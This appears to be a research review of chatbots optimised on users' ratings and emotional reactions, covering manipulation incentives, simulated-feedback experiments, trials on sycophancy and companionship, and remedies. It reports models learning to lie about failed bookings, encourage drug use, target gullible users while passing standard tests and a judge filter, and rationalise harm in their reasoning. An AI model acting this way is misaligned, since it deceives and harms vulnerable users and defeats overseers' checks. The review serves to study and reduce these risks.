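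Carroll and colleagues describe how some common training methods implicitly rely on a person's judgement at a particular time. A recommender that learns from clicks uses the person's judgement at each moment. RLHF is closer to using the person's judgement at the end, since annotators rate a reply after reading it. Manipulation is therefore possible even with a horizon of one, because a reply can change someone's beliefs before she rates it. For example, the tenant who was wrongly told that she would get her deposit back was delighted because she believed the reply.

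Using a person's original preferences throughout has its own problems. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient approved of in his first week might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Relying on original preferences can also lead people to outcomes they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him miserable. An assistant that always followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

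The analysis also explains why researchers have disagreed about horizons. A longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple case, where a single irreversible change to the user raises the average reward by any fixed amount, a long enough horizon always makes that change worthwhile. But a longer horizon can also expose delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

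The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. This result comes from theory and toy examples, and the researchers are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another without having solved the problem. The problem is still serious for affect-based rewards, because a smile or a heart records the judgement of a person the system has already influenced. Designers who use it as a reward have in effect chosen that version of the user as the judge. Some training methods try to remove the incentive to influence users.

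### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on ratings would produce harmful strategies in a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

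In each round of training, the chatbot held many conversations. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with the new version. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from separate good and bad examples, so it suits thumbs data better than ordinary RLHF does.

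The conversations fell into four groups, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the urge and leave out the dangers |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
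| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that the user was more likely to go ahead |
| Politics | A user asks about a political topic and reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in most of these situations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem writes that she may take medicines from work and sell them to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praises her plan and advises her on how to avoid detection.

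The chatbot predictably drifted towards what its users rewarded. In the therapy setting, the researchers simulated users who liked encouragement, so encouraging them scored highest by design. It is more informative that the chatbot learned this behaviour so easily. It started from a safety-trained model and discovered new replies only through random variation, yet its earlier training didn't keep it away from the harmful ones.

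The booking setting probably portrays users most realistically, because it doesn't depend on anyone being unusually vulnerable. Users couldn't see that the tool had failed, so they gave low ratings to a chatbot that admitted the error and high ratings to one that invented a success. Any user who can't check a claim could make the same mistake. However, the tool failed every time, which is unrealistic.

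The advice setting comes closest to changing the user. The chatbot's first reply affected whether the simulated user took the harmful action, and those who took it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is generally unrealistic. It might hold for someone who wins on their first evening of gambling, but not for the month that follows.

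Problematic behaviour also increased significantly when they trained three versions of Google's Gemma-2, so the effect was not limited to Llama. The largest version has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion.

### Targeting a small minority

Most people who tell a therapist about a drug problem probably don't want to be told to take more. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. A system can get positive feedback from "gameable" users by harmful means, while the other users rated harmful encouragement badly. Each conversation opened with notes about the user, which for gameable users included a trait such as being gullible or depending too much on the chatbot.

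Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. There was little sign that the effect weakened as the share of gameable users fell.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose ordinary users give honest replies an average rating of 0.8 and harmful ones 0.1, while gameable users give honest replies 0.3 and harmful ones 0.9.

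| Chatbot's behaviour | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Harmful to everyone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Harmful to gameable users only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Harming every user would sharply lower the company's ratings, and an A/B test would quickly reveal it. Harming only the gameable users raises the average rating by 0.012, and all of that gain comes from them. If each rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, about 18,000 rated conversations per version would usually make the gain statistically significant. The company would see a small, real improvement in satisfaction and no rise in complaints, much as OpenAI saw good test results before its April 2025 update.

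These figures also show how confident the chatbot needs to be. Harmful encouragement gains 0.6 if the user is gameable and loses 0.7 if she isn't, so it pays when the chance that she is gameable exceeds

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 54%.

If only 2% of users are gameable, a cue has to be about 57 times as common among them as among ordinary users to raise the chance that a user is gameable to about 54%. The notes in the experiment were easily strong enough, because they described the gameable users' weakness almost openly. A real chatbot might get equally strong cues from a long conversation history or a memory of earlier chats, but a single ambiguous message would rarely be enough.

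### Remedies and tests that failed

Companies would normally add safety training to offset harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed two public collections of safety examples into every training round, where they made up as much as 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

They also tried having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. In one of several versions, the judge followed written principles, and in another it scored harm on a five-point scale. In another, the chatbot learned from the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

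Filtering conversations with a judge failed in different ways in different settings. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge missed much of this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the failed tool calls and that hiding an error was deceptive.

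The filter removed the lie that users were most likely to discover and left a form of steering that is harder to detect. Someone falsely told that their booking went through will find out at the airport, but someone steered into staying home because of the weather may never find out the truth.

Standard tests often missed the problem too. Williams and colleagues ran one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, which measure whether a model changes its answers or its praise to match a user's stated opinion. Many of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as the original, and the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Mixing in safety examples sometimes made a chatbot score better than before, even though it still harmed users in the therapy setting.

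The harmful habits may not have appeared in the tests because the tests lacked the cues that triggered them. This is likelier than the habits being too narrow to appear anywhere else, since some did carry over to new situations. For example, the chatbot trained in the advice setting also lied about bookings. The researchers compare such cues to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, except that nobody planted these.

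Checking the chatbot's replies to the kinds of users in its training can work better. When given those replies, a judge model identified the harm in the therapy and politics settings. But usually only the company has that data. An outside auditor with a standard set of questions could test the chatbot thoroughly and still never pose as the kind of user who draws out the harmful replies.

### Reasons for a harmful reply

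The researchers also asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write out private reasoning before it replied. They gave it the same conversation twice, changing only the traits in the notes. In the conversation, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days is afraid of losing his job because he is exhausted. He asks whether he should take a little to get through the week.

When the notes describe him as willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family, the chatbot reasons that a relapse would cause more harm and looks for other ways for him to cope. When they describe him as overly dependent on its guidance, it reasons that he needs the drug to keep his income and that agreeing with him will keep him coming back to therapy, then tells him to take the drug.

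Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). The chatbot's reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when that meant misreading what the user had written. This is surprising because the chatbot was trained only on replies, not on written reasoning. Asking a model to think first is therefore a poor safeguard, since the reasoning almost never led the chatbot away from the rewarded behaviour.

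The chatbot's written reasoning is weaker evidence that it intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches its answer. The researchers' prompt, which they describe as very extreme, also told the chatbot to keep asking why it wanted each of its goals, and this may have encouraged it to invent motives. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because training can select a harmful reply whatever explanation the chatbot gives for it.

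### How far the results apply to real users

A language model gave all the ratings in these experiments, which is an obvious limitation. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. Their conclusion requires only that some real users reward harmful replies and that the chatbot can recognise those users. There is some evidence for the first condition, because among rated conversations with Claude, those with the potential to disempower users had a higher share of thumbs-up. Nobody knows what share of users are gameable in the sense of these experiments, and the same person might be gameable about gambling but not about other topics.

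A more technical objection is that the notes gave the game away by calling some users gullible. The researchers checked this by changing the cues:

- With the notes removed but the messages still clearly different, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With only subtle differences between the messages, it struggled when it had one turn but had no trouble with two.
- With identical openings, it could learn about users only from how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary users.
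- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red.

These checks largely answer the objection that the results depended on the word "gullible". But half the users in the checks were gameable. At that share, under the invented ratings above, a cue needs to be only slightly more common among gameable users than among others for targeting to raise the average rating. If 2% of users were gameable, the cue would need to be 57 times as common among them. The results therefore don't show that a chatbot could find a rare group of vulnerable users from subtle cues.

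The models were also small by current standards, so the results could understate or overstate the risk in larger ones. A more capable model would probably be better at recognising vulnerable users and steering them subtly. But it might also start with stronger safety training, and its developer might use a better judge to filter the data.

The conversations used for the main results lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers optimised over up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbot didn't become noticeably more harmful. So their experiments support the claim that training exploits weaknesses users already have. They provide much less support for the claim that a chatbot will learn to reshape a person over weeks, as Bob's system did. The researchers make a similar distinction, calling their result "feedback gaming" and reserving "tampering" for deeper and more lasting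 changes to the user.

Running the same experiment on real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to defend ethically. Williams and colleagues point to a safer study by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators about factual questions and code. They argue that ordinary users should be easier to game than paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about its evaluator but may know a lot about its user. That seems reasonable, though misleading someone about code is very different from encouraging an addiction.

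Later simulations suggest that the problem extends beyond ratings of a single chatbot. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences, as advertisers, election candidates and social media influencers do.

| Setting | Gain for the model | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
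| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

These behaviours emerged even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so an increase of 188.6% means almost three times as much disinformation, which could still be a small amount if the starting level was low. The audiences were again simulated, and real voters or customers may be better or worse at noticing deception. Competition is still a reason for concern, because a company that trains its model to be honest may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer a market without deception.

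## What emotionally optimised systems do to their users

Simulated users have whatever weaknesses researchers give them, so only studies of real people can show how much harm an emotionally rewarding chatbot does. Nearly all of these studies test the effects of a chatbot's behaviour rather than its training. Researchers instruct or adjust a chatbot to be warm, flattering or eager for friendship, then measure what happens to the people who use it. Chai and Meta randomly assigned people to systems optimised on users' reactions, but measured only how much people used them. No published trial appears to have measured how such systems affect users' wellbeing.

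Randomised trials are the strongest evidence because they assign people to chatbots at random. Surveys and usage records cover more natural behaviour but can't easily separate a chatbot's effect on people from their reasons for using it. Case reports describe the most serious harms but are the weakest evidence about causes.

### A month with ChatGPT

In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) gives the main results. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial alongside an analysis of OpenAI's usage data. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each was given one of three versions: text, a professional and distant voice, or a more engaging voice. They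 were also assigned one of three kinds of conversation: personal (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal (such as learning to budget) or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

The two voices differed in their written instructions, and neither learned from the participants' feelings. Earlier training on user ratings may have shaped ChatGPT itself, but the trial didn't vary that training, so it can't show what effect the ratings had.

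The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (use that looks compulsive or unhealthy). They found no significant effect of the assigned version or kind of conversation on any of the four, although the engaging voice did sound happier and more empathetic.

Phang and colleagues reported that people in the voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group. However, that comparison adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, and people chose to spend longer with the voices. Adjusting for time means the groups are no longer alike in the way that random assignment made them. For example, someone who types to a chatbot for twenty minutes a day may be lonelier than someone who spends twenty minutes a day with a voice that encourages long chats.

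On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, and the results would look too good if people who found the chatbot upsetting were more likely to leave. Five minutes a day on an assigned topic is also a weak test of how a chatbot affects someone who seeks it out for comfort.

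### Flattering advice

Changing what a chatbot tells people has clearer effects than changing its voice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning 48 percentage points. The models sided with the author in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the author to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

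The headline figure, that models endorse users 49% more often than people do, seems to average those three results. In the Reddit cases, the human rate was zero because the researchers had picked posts that people condemned. The rates also leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor rejected the action, leaving 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for a typical model. The pattern held when the researchers counted the unclear replies in other ways, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

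Three experiments then tested what flattery does to people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the forum's users had sided against them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much flattery changed these ratings, in points on seven-point scales.

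| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed the effect on either judgement. This suggests agreement harms users more than friendliness does, which the earlier study of warm models couldn't establish because it trained the two together.

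Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more, and in the live chat were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Unlike in the study of Claude's ratings, participants were assigned to the flattering model at random, so the higher ratings can't simply reflect the kind of person who seeks flattery. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would push the model towards the replies that left people less willing to apologise.

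For the live chat in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues instructed the flattering version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore combine the effects of flattery and disapproval. They left out a neutral version because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments measured intentions within minutes, not whether anyone later made up with a friend.

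*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better comparison and a longer period. In one of its five studies, people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a control group did not talk to an AI. The paper concludes that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. If that is right, the woman whose chatbot blamed her sister may find their next conversation more of an effort, even if the quarrel ends.

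### Chatbots that seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested friendliness in finer steps, using Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings outsiders can modify. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Multiplying the vector by a positive number made the model joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show interest in a bond with the user, while a negative number made it cold and formal. The model wasn't trained on participants' feelings, so this is another test of the effects of a model's behaviour.

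The main trial assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths for four weeks, with a five-to-ten-minute conversation each weekday. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first seven rows use 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
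| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The friendlier versions briefly improved people's mood and made them more attached to the AI, but did not measurably improve their wellbeing. The margins of error were narrow, so a large average effect on wellbeing in either direction is unlikely, at least at this level of exposure.

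In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the friendly versions and come to like the formal ones more. A company that trains on reactions to single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy such a chatbot a month later. Even at first, more friendliness wasn't always better, and a moderate strength did best on both appeal and attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to that strength.

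While the appeal fell, sadness at the end of conversations rose, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, and treat wanting more while liking less as a warning sign. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by both trends. Liking and wanting rose together in 45% of people, but 23%, including some who had the cold versions, came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking versions, about one additional person showed this pattern, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the figure was one in 11.

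"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, since feeling sadder when a chat ends is much milder than being unable to stop. The result is more worrying as a sign of where the pattern could lead, because it came from short daily conversations in a general sample of adults, not from people who had sought out a companion.

### Evidence of benefit

The best argument for companion chatbots is that they can relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites studies that found this effect, and another in which 3% of Replika's users credited the app with preventing suicide. Users' accounts can't prove what would have happened without the app, but if even a fraction of those people are right, the benefit is large, and a rule that made every chatbot cold would do some harm.

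Longer trials are less encouraging. The review describes one that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive. In another study, talking to a random human peer reduced loneliness more than talking to a highly supportive chatbot did.

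*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people stopped using AI. The 306 people who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the 319 who gave it up for a day, and had more contact with others. The evidence for the effect on loneliness is only moderately strong (p = 0.028), and the participants used AI for work and entertainment as well as company. They also knew they had given up AI, which may itself have prompted them to contact friends more.

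These findings can all be true. A lonely man may feel better after an evening with a chatbot but be lonelier by the end of the month if such evenings replace time with other people. A reward based on his mood would reflect only the better evening.

### What heavy use shows

One consistent pattern in the OpenAI and MIT trial was that participants who used ChatGPT more, whichever version they had, ended up lonelier, less sociable, more dependent and with more signs of problematic use. Participants chose how much to use it rather than being randomly assigned an amount, so this pattern is a correlation. Time spent had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socialising, which means it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

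The cause could run in either direction. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more. The least sociable also tended to improve during the month, but this would be expected even if ChatGPT had no effect, since a person who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually bad week will probably score better later.

OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them, to look for signs such as users seeking support, sharing problems or being called by a pet name. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Effects on such a small group may barely change an average. If a chatbot raised dependence by one point on a five-point scale for 1% of its users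 and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.01 points.

Usage data on voice mode can be misleading. On the platform, most of the classifiers were triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations were generally more emotional. The results probably differ because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

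*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. However, something else, such as a divorce or an illness, could have caused both the companionship and the lower wellbeing.

### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users reacted as if someone close to them had died. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who called the old model "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February, and users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts.

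*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts from the protest and found emotional attachment in 402, or 27%. Many complaints were practical. One user called the loss "a huge blow to business", and paying customers objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of tool without warning. People who post in a campaign are also unlikely to be typical of the model's users.

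Attached users' distress at losing GPT-4o doesn't settle whether it had been good for them, since people miss cigarettes as well as friends who move away. The results from Kirk and colleagues suggest that both kinds of attachment exist. Some people came to want the AI while liking it less, though more came to both like and want it. The most useful evidence would be how GPT-4o's users were doing some months after the loss, but nobody seems to have followed them up. If they were seeing more of their friends, dependence would seem more likely, whereas if they were still lonelier than before the loss, they had probably lost something valuable.

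The protests also raise a safety problem, because users' attachment made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, the model whose sycophancy it had tried to correct that April.

### Reports of delusion and suicide

Journalists have reported cases of "AI psychosis" or "delusional spirals", in which a person's delusions grow during a long exchange with a chatbot. The person may come to believe that the chatbot is conscious, that it has a divine message or that it has revealed a conspiracy. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that some of these conversations came before a psychiatric hospitalisation, a suicide or an act of violence.

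Some of the effects on users are well documented. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people, whom the researchers found through a survey and a support group for people harmed by AI. In one case, the user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had investigated several of the cases and corroborated events described in the logs. But the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how common such cases are.

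It is much harder to show that a chatbot caused the illness. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites a review that found 17 possible cases in the media, none clinically validated. Doctors have seen patients with emerging psychosis or mania who used chatbots excessively, but mania can itself cause excessive use. Coincidence is also likely, because ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. If one person in 10,000 developed a psychotic illness in a given year, about 40,000 of those users would become ill even if ChatGPT had no effect.

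The logs are better evidence than timing alone because they include what the chatbot wrote. A reply that confirms a delusion, as some of Claude's did, could plausibly make it worse. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over the deaths of young users allege that companies put engagement ahead of safety.

Even if a chatbot harmed someone by agreeing with them, a reward based on users' feelings may not have caused the agreement. As with clingy goodbyes, the cause could be imitation, instructions or the pattern of a very long conversation. OpenAI thinks thumbs ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, but no one has traced a particular user's delusion to those ratings.

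Researchers can test part of this without endangering anyone. *DelusionEval* takes real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, stops the conversations at 589 points, and examines how other chatbots would reply. Recent chatbots still showed behaviours typical of the spirals. A company could run the same test on two copies of a model, one trained with users' ratings and one without. That would show whether training on the ratings makes such replies more common, but not how the replies affect people.

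### Who seems most at risk

Heavy users are the group most consistently linked to worse outcomes, both in the trial and in OpenAI's usage data. This correlation is well supported and helps in deciding whom to check on, but it doesn't show that cutting down would help them. In the trial, dependence was also higher among people who had used companion chatbots before, who trusted ChatGPT more or who saw it as a friend. These links are more tentative because the researchers tested many traits without predicting the results, and measured trust and perceived friendship at the end, when dependence might already have influenced them.

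Flattery seems to work on almost anyone. Cheng and colleagues found that its effects held across age, personality and familiarity with AI, though in one experiment people with positive attitudes to AI were more easily persuaded that they were right. Serious delusions are probably a risk mainly for people already vulnerable to psychosis, but that is an inference from how the illness works, not a result of these studies. The main trials of ChatGPT, flattery and relationship-seeking AI recruited adults, so they offer little guidance on teenagers, even though the deaths of teenagers prompted several of the lawsuits.

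## Rewards, training methods and tests that lower the risk

Developers can weaken the link between pleasing people and earning reward by changing what they measure, how the reward uses those measurements, how they train the model, or which tests a new version must pass before release. Nobody has measured how much it would reduce harm if companies stopped training chatbots on users' feelings.

### Asking again later

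Suppose the tenant rates the chatbot's answer about her deposit out of 5, first on the spot and again a week later, after she has heard from the landlord.

| Answer | Rating on the spot | Rating a week later |
|---|---|---|
| True: he can keep the deposit | 2 | 4 |
| False: he must return it | 5 | 1 |

Training on the first rating rewards the false answer. To reward the true one, the company can train on the later rating alone or on an average that gives the later rating more than half the weight. With equal weights, both answers score 3.

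Few people will answer a survey about last week's conversation. If 10% do, and the company uses the first rating for everyone else, the false answer still scores higher, 4.6 to 2.2. The company would do better to train a reward model only on the later ratings, although people who reply may be unusually pleased or angry.

Collecting later ratings is slow, and it means letting people act on bad advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the wait instead. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has four steps:

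1. The chatbot advises a customer who can't see the details of three products.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
4. An evaluator who has seen this outcome rates the conversation.

An ordinary rating depends partly on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can inflate that expectation. The outcome that the world model simulates depends on what the customer bought, not on what the chatbot claimed about it. Liang and colleagues argue that even if the world model makes mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer as long as its claims can't influence those mistakes.

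Another language model simulated the customers and evaluators during training. Training on ordinary ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the value customers got, and the chatbot learned to claim falsely that products met their needs. Training on ratings given with hindsight raised both satisfaction and value. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two trained chatbots. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the customer's requirement. Otherwise, its score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

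| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that looked only at immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between these chatbots.

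This is good evidence for hindsight ratings where a later fact settles the matter. The researchers gave each shopper a definite requirement, and participants chose from set questions with pre-written answers. A quarrel between sisters has no comparable requirement to check against, so a simulation in which the sister apologises would mostly reflect the world model's assumptions about families. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more adaptive simulations.

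Hindsight also misses harms that people never discover. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything got no new information, so someone wrongly talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower her rating. Likewise, most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still held them afterwards.

### Surveys and quality scores

Social media companies have more experience with alternatives to engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Some of its conclusions rest on experiments that the companies haven't published.

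One alternative is to ask a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time. A model learns from their answers to predict how other users would respond, and the ranker adds the prediction to each post's score. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

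Surveying a random sample of users would help chatbot developers too, because heart reactions come only from people who choose to give them. But predictions of survey answers can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. People also tend to give 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also test different questions until they find one whose answers support a decision they already favour.

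A quality score rates content independently of the individual viewer. Trained raters or a classifier might score a post for how informative or spammy it is. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

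These results should reassure a company that fears losing customers, but they don't show that anyone was better off, because success was still measured by use.

Several platforms also found that posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other tend to be better. A chatbot developer could apply this idea by having people with no stake in a user's quarrel rate the reply. This should reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about independent raters is right.

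### Wellbeing scores are proxies too

Instead of using these substitutes, a company could ask users how their lives are going, but a single product change rarely affects their answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" changes and found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had the changes and a group that had gone six months without them. Instagram found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on wellbeing.

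By the usual conventions, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each group to detect an effect of 0.01. Only the largest companies could run such tests, and even they couldn't do so for every small update.

A wellbeing score can also rise without anyone's life improving. For example, a chatbot could persuade a lonely man that he never needed friends, and he might then report being more satisfied. Expressed happiness, which Hume AI proposed to optimise, has the same weakness over a shorter period. Narrower questions are more useful. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found general wellbeing very hard to improve.

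### Using affect as a limit or an alarm

A developer can keep the thumbs-up in the reward but cap how much it adds. In the earlier business-plan example, half of users approved of the honest answer and 80% approved of the flattering one. With a weight of 3 on approval, training produced flattery 53% of the time. If the developer ignores any approval above 50%, both answers get the same approval reward, and the main reward reduces flattery to 1%. An honest but needlessly rude answer that pleased only 30% of users would still lose reward.

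The right limit varies between prompts. Suppose an honest answer about a frightening symptom pleases only 20% of users, false comfort pleases 80%, and the other numbers stay the same. The 50% limit still leaves false comfort 30 points ahead, so it appears 53% of the time. A 20% limit on every prompt would fix this case but make the signal nearly useless for other prompts.

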